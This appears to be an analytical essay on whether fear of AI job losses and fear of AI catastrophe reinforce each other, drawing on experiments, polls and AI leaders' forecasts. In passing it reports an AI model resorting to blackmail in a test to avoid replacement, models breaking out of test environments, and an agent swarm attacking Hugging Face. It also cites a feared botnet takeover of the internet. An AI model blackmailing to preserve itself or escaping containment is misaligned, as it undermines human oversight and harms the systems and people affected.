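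In the June experiment, the existential headlines changed ratings of immediate risks by +0.14 on the ten-point capability scale, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.27. Those two numbers imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to +0.39. A large fall is therefore unlikely, but the interval includes both zero and a rise as big as the 0.31 increase in ratings of existential risks, so the result is compatible with either no link or a strong one.

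Part of the problem is that headlines change people's minds only weakly. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-point rise in catastrophe fear raises job-loss fear by 0.3 points. Headlines that raise catastrophe fear by 0.25 points would then raise job-loss fear by only 0.075 points. If job-loss ratings vary as much as the ratings of immediate risks did, an experiment would need about 18,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The June experiment had 4,800, so it could easily have missed a real but moderate link.

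Even if both fears clearly rose, it would be uncertain whether one had raised the other. In February, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points, about two thirds of the rise for existential harms. People may have become more afraid of catastrophe, and that fear may then have spread to other harms. But the headlines may instead have made AI seem more powerful, which would raise both ratings directly without either fear reinforcing the other. Answers to a question about what AI is "capable of" are especially likely to reflect how powerful AI seems.

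To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a message that made catastrophe seem more likely without making AI seem more capable, such as news that AI companies had cut back on safety testing. If job-loss fear still rose, the common-cause explanation would be harder to defend, although distrust of the companies could raise both fears too. The 314-person experiment with stories about AI controlling humans does not show which explanation is right, because the stories may have raised job-loss fear directly.

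### Telling people when AI will arrive

The March 2024 experiment varied the timeline instead, giving people arrival dates of 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group received no date. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran it with 2,440 US adults, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes the work. Participants reported how worried they were, when they expected automation to happen and what the government should do about it.

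According to UC Merced, the forecasts did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses or how much they supported policies such as retraining workers.

Accounts of the study differ on which date worried people most. UC Merced's release opens by saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* suggests that the distant date worried people slightly more, which fits the finding that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Both accounts describe a small effect.

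The order of the dates may not mean much. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two groups would need to be about 0.11 standard deviations to be significant. Suppose the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 forecast by 0.09. Only the 2060 result would be significant, but the 0.04 difference between the two effects would be far too small to distinguish from chance.

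The difference could also be real. In March 2024, many people may have dismissed the 2026 forecast because they found it hard to believe that AI would transform work within two years. A forecast for 2060 is easier to believe. If so, a prediction can be too extreme to frighten people, and catastrophe warnings might fail to frighten them for the same reason.

Menon and Zhang's experiment is also relevant to belief in rapid AI progress as a possible common cause of both fears. If that belief drives both, then persuading people that AI will arrive soon should raise both. But the forecasts barely changed people's estimates of when automation would affect jobs. The small effect on worry is therefore weak evidence against this explanation, because the treatment may not have changed how fast people believed AI was progressing.

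### Would the results be the same now?

Both sets of experiments date from the first half of 2024, and public opinion has changed since. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

These changes could make a warning weaker or stronger. People who have already heard many predictions about AI have less to learn from five more headlines, and those who already expect large job losses have less room to become more pessimistic. But someone who uses AI every week may find a warning more believable than she would have in 2024. The nearest date in Menon and Zhang's experiment has also arrived, so a new version would need new dates. Participants could also compare the old forecasts with what they have seen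 at work.

There is no strong reason to think either effect dominates. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat Hoes and Gilardi's design and report concern about jobs separately.

### Does job news raise catastrophe fear?

Even less evidence supports the other half of the reinforcement hypothesis, that fear of job loss increases existential dread. No published experiment appears to have given randomly chosen people information about job automation and then measured whether they thought an AI catastrophe was more likely.

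Economists have run experiments with treatments that could help answer this question. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022) studied how the threat of automation affects US workers' political views and their plans to retrain, change occupation or join a union. *The End of Work is Near, Isn't It?* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) examined whether research findings about automation affect people's worries about the labour market and their views on policy. Neither project was designed to find out whether a worker who becomes more afraid for her job also becomes more afraid for humanity.

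Menon and Zhang's results are a reason not to expect a large effect from such a treatment. If a forecast about AI and jobs barely changes people's views about jobs, it will probably change their views about extinction even less.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closest to a test in this direction. One group read headlines about immediate risks, and all the groups rated existential risks. Comparing that group with the control group would show whether news of present harms raises fear of catastrophe. The article concentrates on the effect of the existential headlines, but they have published their data, so other researchers could make the comparison. The test would still be imperfect because the headlines covered immediate risks in general. If fear of catastrophe rose, stories about misinformation or bias might be responsible, rather than stories about job loss.

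A better experiment would use two messages about the same AI system. One would describe a company that adopted it and laid off half its accountants. The other would describe the same system and accounting work, but no layoffs. Any difference in catastrophe fear would then come from the job losses and not from learning what AI can do. If both messages raised catastrophe fear equally compared with a control group, people would be responding to AI's capabilities rather than to fear of job loss.

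### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, warnings about rogue AI agents filled the news. This was a rough natural experiment, because millions of people heard much more about catastrophe than they had a month before. If catastrophe fear raises job-loss fear, job-loss fear should have risen soon after.

Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, which allows the clearest comparison. The share answering "more harm" was 55% in March and 53% in September, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. Yet in the same September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The warnings do not seem to have made people much gloomier about AI's effect on their daily lives.

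That is some evidence against a large spillover, but the question does not mention jobs. Answers to it had moved with job-loss fear between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points and the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14. But in surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose only from 51% in August 2024 to 52% in June 2026, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points. Americans can become more pessimistic about jobs without becoming more negative about AI in general, so steady answers to a general question do not prove that job-loss fear held steady.

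There is also some doubt about how much the warnings raised fear of catastrophe. Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for its question on human survival. In a poll that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 45% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but its question was worded differently, so the gap between 45% and 73% does not measure a change in opinion. YouGov did report in late September that Americans' concerns about AI were rising quickly, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar trend in Britain after a week of warnings. Neither headline separates fear of catastrophe from fear for jobs.

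For job-loss fear, the best test would compare answers to an identical question about jobs before and after September. Several polls provide a baseline:

| Poll | Question | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (employed people) | 21% (April 2025), 30% (March 2026) |
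| YouGov | AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 63% (February 2026), 64% (March–April 2026) |
| CBS News | AI will decrease the number of US jobs | 65% (May 2026) |
| Pew | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (August 2024), 71% (June 2026) |

The May poll by CBS News (2026) is a useful baseline because it came only four months before the warnings. In September, CBS News reported that Americans were concerned that AI might take jobs. That finding alone cannot show a rise, because people can be concerned about this without expecting fewer jobs.

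A simple before-and-after comparison of the Quinnipiac figures could mislead, because the share expecting fewer job opportunities was already rising by about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, it would have reached about 77% by the end of September without any warnings. Someone who compared 70% in March with 77% in September might wrongly attribute the rise to the catastrophe warnings. Gallup (2026) also found that the share who thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

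YouGov's question is a better starting point because the answers had been stable. YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, and the figure had barely moved by early April. A jump after the September warnings would therefore stand out, while a similar jump in Quinnipiac's series could be a continuation of its earlier trend.

Even a sudden jump could have other causes. September's news also covered the economic race between the US and China to develop AI, which might have made readers more worried about jobs without making them think about extinction. Some of the people who warn of catastrophe also predict job losses, and if they mentioned both dangers in the same interview, the public would have heard two warnings at once.

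Comparing groups could remove some of these problems. In YouGov's figures, concern about AI ending humanity rose 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while it fell one point among conservatives. If fear of catastrophe raises fear of job loss, fear of job loss should have grown faster among liberals over the same period. With the illustrative link of 0.3, the difference would be about six points, which a large poll could detect. The comparison would control for layoffs and product releases that affected both groups equally, but not for liberal politicians and media talking more about AI and jobs, which could produce the same pattern even if fear of extinction had no effect.

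## Why do the same people predict both job losses and catastrophe, and are they believed?

Several of the best-known people in AI have publicly predicted large job losses and warned of a risk of catastrophe. If the public hears about both dangers from the same few people, the two fears could rise together without either causing the other. But having the same source could also let one fear strengthen the other, because someone who sees a forecast about jobs come true may start to believe what the forecaster said about extinction.

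### Who makes both predictions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the clearest example. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the same article that carried the interview, also reported that Anthropic's newest model had resorted to blackmail in a test in response to engineers' plans to replace it.

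Amodei repeated the job forecast in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He also warned there of AI-enabled dictatorship and of biological attacks with casualties "potentially in the millions or more" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

Amodei then seemed to soften. At a press event in May 2026, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) treated this as a change of story. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that lasting job loss was a "decent possibility" and might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

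The May remark was probably a smaller retreat than it looked. Amodei had used the same 90% arithmetic in his January essay to describe how farm machinery made farmers more productive for a while. In that account, this stage ended when machines could do almost everything, and farm employment fell steeply. He also said in May that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

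Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has changed his mind more clearly. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits his 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2025 he predicted that "a lot of jobs will go away", according to Moneywise's *Sam Altman says he was initially wrong about AI*. But in May 2026 he told a banking conference that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and Carrier Management (2026) quotes him as saying his intuitions "were just off". The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sam Altman Says He's 'Delighted To Be Wrong' About AI's Impact* reports that he also rejected the "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about.

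Altman has largely stopped warning about job losses but has renewed his warnings about catastrophe. By late August, he was criticising the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). Yet in September he backed a slowdown on safety grounds, and in November he and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become. Under the plan, companies would need safeguards before each step up in intelligence, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

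Elon Musk told the British prime minister in 2023 that a time would come when no job is needed, and in 2024 he put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10–20%. In 2024 he expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he expected it by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He has since estimated a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years, and he has also predicted massive unemployment.

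Less famous researchers make similar forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported that two Anthropic researchers expected widespread automation of white-collar work within a few years, and a "pretty terrible decade" for people if robotics lags behind.

### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on social media that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

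Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. This time, two senior Anthropic employees agreed with much of what the departing researcher said, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees at AI companies tend to be more worried the more senior they are.

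People in the industry were already uneasy. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for ways to slow the automation of AI research. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, a swarm of AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation. He argued for slowing down because AI had become good enough at building its successors that progress could outrun people's ability to control it, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I.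 Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed that the pace should slow.

These warnings were mainly about catastrophe. Amodei included "serious economic disruption" in his opening list of risks, but both of his reasons for slowing down concerned control of AI. This makes September a better natural experiment in whether warnings of catastrophe also raise fear of job loss, because new forecasts about jobs would be an unlikely explanation for any rise. However, Coxon also wrote that AI would soon "revolutionize any field overnight", which an accountant or a translator could easily take as a warning about work.

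### One premise behind both forecasts

Both forecasts start from the premise that AI will soon be able to do most cognitive work. Amodei describes such AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Fortune (2026) reports that he expected AI to match human abilities within two years. But he forecast the loss of only half of entry-level office jobs, over as long as five years, because he thinks businesses will take time to adopt AI.

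The premise leads to mass unemployment only if people will not move to other work, as farmers once moved to factories. Amodei's main argument that they will not is that a machine that only harvests wheat leaves people plenty to do, but an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities could also do the new jobs that normally replace the old ones. It would also affect finance, consulting and law at the same time, so a junior lawyer could not escape by retraining as a financial analyst. And when users find something the AI does badly, developers train the next model to do it better, which closes gaps that human workers might otherwise have filled.

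The same breadth of ability makes loss of control more frightening. An AI that can do the work of lawyers, programmers and strategists could also hack, persuade and plan. To expect catastrophe, a person must also assume that people would fail to align or restrain such a system, which the automation of work may or may not make more plausible.

The two forecasts share a premise, so one person's estimates of both can rise or fall together. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of mass unemployment and a 15% chance of catastrophe if the premise is true, and no chance of either if it is false. She then sees an impressive new model and raises her estimate that the premise is true from 20% to 60%. Her estimate for mass unemployment rises from 14% to 42%, and her estimate for catastrophe rises from 3% to 9%. Both tripled because she became more confident in the premise, not because one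 raised the other. The same could happen to people who hear the forecasts.

The two forecasts can also conflict. Amodei begins the economic part of his January essay by setting aside the security risks, or assuming that people have solved them. Lasting unemployment is a problem only if humanity survives. Someone who became nearly certain of extinction within five years should therefore worry less about unemployment in 2040, even if she expects layoffs before then.

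### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics also say AI executives make both predictions because alarming forecasts advertise a powerful product. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". The British trade publication Computing argues in *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* that talk of lost jobs and human extinction was aimed at investors, who put in money because they feared missing out on the gains.

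*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a different accusation from the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei's September essay made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. On this view, warnings are meant to bring in rules that hold back competitors, which would benefit Anthropic even if the warnings put off some customers.

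The advertising explanation fits the job forecasts better than the extinction forecasts. An employer might well buy software that can do the work of half its junior analysts, and Amodei gave his May 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting his models' abilities. It is harder to see why an employer would choose a product because it might kill everyone, although an investor might take the danger as a sign of the technology's power.

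Amodei replies that public concern is not a marketing problem, because people "correctly perceive" that the risks are real. He can also point to proposals that would cost his company money. In 2025 he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, and in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Public warnings also carry legal risks, because future plaintiffs could quote a chief executive who says that his industry's products could kill people. Hubinger and Marks made their statements while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company would normally want its staff to sound reassuring.

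Some of these sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than others. A law that binds every AI company might hurt small competitors most, so asking for one is consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest. A delay that no competitor has to match is more convincing. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Still, six weeks is a modest sacrifice for a company reportedly seeking a valuation close to $2 trillion.

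Critics have also used commercial motives to explain softer forecasts. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* notes that the two men softened their job forecasts just in time for their companies' share sales. Lichtenberg similarly suggests that optimism may have become more useful to Amodei, but allows that new evidence may have changed Amodei's mind. A company's interests can change, so both alarm and reassurance could be marketing, but an explanation that fits any statement is very hard to test. Critics would make a stronger case if they said in advance which message a company's interests favour.

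Marketing also cannot explain why people with no AI product to sell hold similar views. Hinton had left Google, and Coxon gave up his job. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about such an outcome from losing control of AI. These numbers are rough, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and the second figure should not be higher than the first. But they show that many researchers took the risk seriously before the release of ChatGPT, when there was much less money to be made from AI.

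A warning can be true even if the person giving it has something to gain, just as a locksmith who profits from telling people that their locks are weak is sometimes right.

### People who reject the forecasts

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects both forecasts. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, including that it will eliminate so many jobs. Huang expects some jobs to disappear and many new ones to appear, because companies that become more productive usually hire more people. He also thinks AI will be safer if companies develop it in the open. In January 2026 he complained that respected people had done damage by spreading end-of-the-world stories. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

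Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, similarly points to agriculture, electricity and the internet as cases where the economy replaced the jobs it lost, though he admits a town that loses its factory may not benefit. Some economists add that when AI makes a service such as legal advice cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employment in the field grows. This is the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

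The most detailed challenge to Amodei's job forecast comes from his own company. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not significantly affected the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, sets out his evidence:

- US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, far below the 10–20% in Amodei's forecast.
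- Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among other workers.
- No occupation in the US government's database had all of its tasks handled by Claude.
- People with more expertise in a subject got better results from Claude, which suggests that it often adds to human skill.

McCrory did find that hiring of young people had weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. Amodei had singled out that group, so the evidence is not entirely against him.

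The figures show that the fastest version of Amodei's forecast was wrong, since a year had passed without mass unemployment. The slowest version runs until 2030, so the figures cannot refute it. Amodei wrote in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. McCrory does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027, but he accepts that more extreme outcomes are possible if AI starts to automate innovation. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI was starting to do this in its own field, so much of their disagreement is about how soon AI's growing abilities will affect employment.

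### Does a failed job forecast discredit a catastrophe forecast?

If people judge forecasters by their record, what happens to jobs should affect how seriously they take the same forecasters' warnings of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster understands AI. She thinks his forecast of job losses has an 80% chance of coming true if he does, and a 30% chance if he doesn't. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if he understands AI, and at 1% if he doesn't. The table shows how her estimates should change depending on whether the job forecast comes true.

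| Job forecast | Chance that he understands AI | Her catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | 50% | 8% |
| Came true | 73% | 11% |
| Failed | 22% | 4% |

This is one way job losses could raise fear of catastrophe. By the same reasoning, every year without mass unemployment should make her less afraid of extinction.

But the calculation treats "understanding AI" as a single skill, and Hinton's best-known mistake suggests that it is at least two. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better at the work within about five years. Hospitals kept hiring them. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, which used AI extensively, had increased its radiology staff by 55%, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing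 but not the direction.

AI did become very good at finding abnormalities in scans. Hinton's larger mistake was to treat reading scans as the whole job, when radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. OpenAI made a similar mistake, by Altman's account. CommBank's *'We try to think out loud'* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects.

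Someone who is good at predicting what AI can do may therefore be bad at predicting what employers will do with it. The radiologist forecast is good evidence against Hinton's judgment of labour markets, but weaker evidence against his catastrophe estimate, which depends more on what AI will be able to do and whether people can control it. It should still lower confidence in that estimate somewhat, because Hinton was too quick to infer a large change in the world from an AI's success at a narrow task, and a forecast of catastrophe could contain the same mistake.

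Most people probably don't track forecasters' records this carefully. Altman and Amodei softened their job forecasts in May 2026, and the news covered it extensively. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs was higher in Pew's June survey than in 2024. The softer forecasts may have limited the rise, but they did not reverse it.

British opinion is also pessimistic. King's College London surveyed 2,000 members of the public, 1,000 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 500 employers. Computing reports that nearly six in ten members of the public agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A similar share, 57%, expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, so people who agreed with Amodei may have already held a similar view, and his name may have made little difference. Employers were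 more optimistic, and nearly half thought AI would create as many jobs as it displaced.

Students' answers suggest that people can be frightened about the future of work without following what is happening to jobs now. One in three students thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with one in five members of the public. But students were more than twice as likely as the public to believe, wrongly, that graduate vacancies had increased since 2022. People who do not know whether vacancies are rising or falling can hardly use that trend to judge Amodei's record.

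An experiment could test whether the result of one forecast changes how much people believe another. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group about Hinton's failed radiologist forecast, tell another about a forecast of his that came true, and then ask both groups how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Lower estimates from the first group would show that a failed forecast about jobs makes extinction warnings less believable. The researchers could also vary whether the failed forecast was about AI's abilities or employment, to find out whether people treat predicting each as a separate skill.

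### How people can distrust the source and believe the warning

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% of Americans, or nearly two thirds of those concerned, must also distrust the leaders.

Far fewer people think the warnings are a trick. In the Politico poll that Landymore describes, 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about existential risks were a marketing stunt, and 17% were almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. If the two polls reached similar people, at least 48% of Americans distrust AI leaders but do not call their warnings a stunt.

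These views are compatible because a person may believe that Amodei knows what his models can do and still doubt that he will put safety ahead of profit. She may also find a warning more convincing because it seems to go against the speaker's interests. People who would not trust a tobacco company's claim that a cigarette is safe would probably believe its admission that cigarettes cause cancer. This reasoning fails for anyone who thinks the warnings are marketing, since a warning that helps sell the product serves the speaker's interests.

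Distrust can also increase fear directly, because AI seems more dangerous in careless hands. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, as we would expect from people who believe in the danger and don't trust the companies to deal with it. Distrust could increase fear of job loss in the same way, since someone who expects executives to keep the gains from automation has more reason to fear it than someone who expects a generous safety net. In the King's survey, around six in ten people in almost every group expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large corporations, and only 7% of the public expected society to share them fairly.

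If distrust raises both fears, discrediting the people who make these predictions might not calm anyone. Someone who decided that Altman was dishonest could doubt his forecasts more and also worry more about what his company was building.

AI leaders may have more influence over what people think about than over what they believe. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's resignation, and how the chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further. Reading Hubinger's estimate can make someone think about extinction even if she distrusts everyone at Anthropic. She may then judge how likely extinction is by other evidence, including what she has seen AI do at her own workplace.

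## Does seeing one's own field automated make catastrophe forecasts more believable?

During 2026, AI solved problems that professional mathematicians had worked on for decades, and some programmers stopped doing most of their own technical work. If watching AI take over their field makes people more likely to believe forecasts of catastrophe, mathematicians and programmers should be among the first to show this effect.

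### What the experience could change

Suppose a translator has always dismissed warnings about extinction because she doubts that AI, which cannot translate irony, will ever be very capable. Then it translates a comic novel better than she could. She has lost her main reason for doubt. She can also judge the translation better than most people because she knows how hard the novel was to translate, while someone who reads about it in a newspaper has to trust the journalist.

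The experience may also affect her in ways that have little to do with evidence. People tend to think an event is more likely when examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic), and she will remember that week more easily than any article. AI now threatens her income and standing, so she may also pay attention to warnings she used to skip.

A retired colleague would know just as well how hard the novel was to translate, but would have no job to lose. If both women raise their catastrophe estimates by the same amount, they are probably responding to the evidence about AI. If the working translator raises hers by more, the threat to her job may explain the difference.

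Equal rises would suggest a common cause, namely a new belief about how powerful AI is. A larger rise in the working translator would suggest that the two fears reinforce each other.

Experience may persuade people more than forecasts do. Menon and Zhang's predictions about when AI would arrive barely changed what people expected to happen to jobs. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) notes that information about automation often fails to change people's behaviour even when exposure to the technology itself does.

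### What AI solved in 2026

Three years ago, leading AI models struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had previously solved only one of them. OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions in October. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

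In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts about three famous problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI's help.

Mathematicians had little time to absorb one result before the next arrived. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says he kept postponing a post about AI because something "massive" happened whenever he was ready to write it.

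### What young mathematicians worry about

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked graduate students and postdocs how they felt about AI in math. Their paper, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, reports 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the US, collected between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% of respondents were graduate students. All replied after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and almost all before OpenAI released its 700 solutions.

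Of the 266 people who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay than they were a couple of months earlier. Many were worried about jobs. One feared that universities would choose AI over a postdoc who costs twenty times as much. Another wondered what use a mathematician with a tenure-track job would be in five or ten years, and a third asked how hiring committees could recognise talent if AI could replicate a candidate's papers. But some might leave for other reasons, such as one respondent who disliked doing mathematics with as much AI as possible and might prefer to quit.

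The survey also included open questions, and Brandenberger and colleagues printed a random selection of about half the answers from people who had agreed to be quoted. A count of these 120 answers found seven that refer to human extinction or existential risk from AI. One of the seven came from a respondent who felt like a dinosaur worrying that the shadow of an incoming meteor would spoil a trip to the beach.

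| Topic of the question | Printed answers | Refer to extinction or existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Career and the job market | 29 | 1 |
| AI's effect on the respondent's research (two questions) | 39 | 0 |
| Which concerns worry the respondent most | 12 | 3 |
| Long-term health of the field | 6 | 0 |
| Final thoughts | 34 | 3 |

These figures do not show how many young mathematicians fear a catastrophe. The questions were about mathematics, and someone answering a question about the job market has little reason to bring up extinction. The seven answers could also have come from as few as three people, since one person could answer several questions.

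The written answers are more informative. In the 39 answers about their own research, respondents described the experience that is supposed to make catastrophe more believable. They wrote about AI beating them to results, finding errors in their proofs and making them feel lazy, but none of them discussed extinction. Of the seven people who mentioned extinction, none said AI's success in mathematics had changed their mind. One instead cited the "large fraction of informed and thoughtful people" who expect everyone to die within a few years.

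In four of the seven answers, fear of catastrophe seems to crowd out worry about the future of the profession more than reinforce it. One is the dinosaur comparison. Another respondent found it hard to worry about whether mathematics would be rewarding in ten years when there might be no people left to do it. A third called concern about mathematics in particular "parochial", and a fourth felt strange ticking any of the boxes about the field's problems. These respondents may still worry about their next job application.

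Another of the seven clearly had both fears. This person was concerned about human extinction, but said most of their anxiety about AI came from not knowing whether they would be able to find a job.

The survey has other limits. Respondents heard about it from colleagues, departmental email lists and group chats, and people upset about AI may have been keener to reply. Brandenberger and colleagues warn readers not to treat the survey as rigorous data collection.

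### Aaronson's warning signs

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes the connection that those respondents did not. A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalled that twenty years ago, sceptics like him thought it implausible that a superintelligence could take over the world without warning. They expected to see signs first, and thought the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Prize Problems.

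Aaronson argues that these signs have now appeared, so anyone who accepted the test in 2006 should be alarmed. He is impatient ("No backsies," he writes) with people who answer every new achievement by naming something AI still cannot do.

One merit of this argument is that the sceptics named solving Navier–Stokes as a sign of dangerous AI long before the news in September, so they did not choose the test to fit the result. But the test had two parts, and the escape of AI agents is much closer to a loss of control than a proof about fluids is. Both happened within a few months, and Aaronson might have been far less alarmed by the mathematics alone. Warning signs can also appear without the expected disaster, so how far they should raise an estimate of catastrophe is a separate question.

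Most of the argument is about evidence, and it would be just as persuasive to someone who had never proved a theorem. But Aaronson also describes a feeling in the pit of his stomach when he puts his children to bed and wonders what future they can have and what they could learn now that would be relevant to it. He no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about careers. Dread about the future and worry about work are hard to separate in this passage, although the work he worries about is his children's and his students', not his own.

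Jacob Tsimerman is a similar case. In July, he received a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians now do. Understanding AI's article attributes both his worry about AI safety and his pessimism about the profession to rapid progress in AI. If so, the two have a common cause.

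Neither man seems likely to lose his job. If personal fear of job loss made mathematicians believe in catastrophe, we would expect to see the connection mainly among graduate students with no job lined up. Two people are far too few to settle the matter, but their accounts fit a change in beliefs about AI better than a spillover from personal job-loss fear.

### Grieving for mathematics

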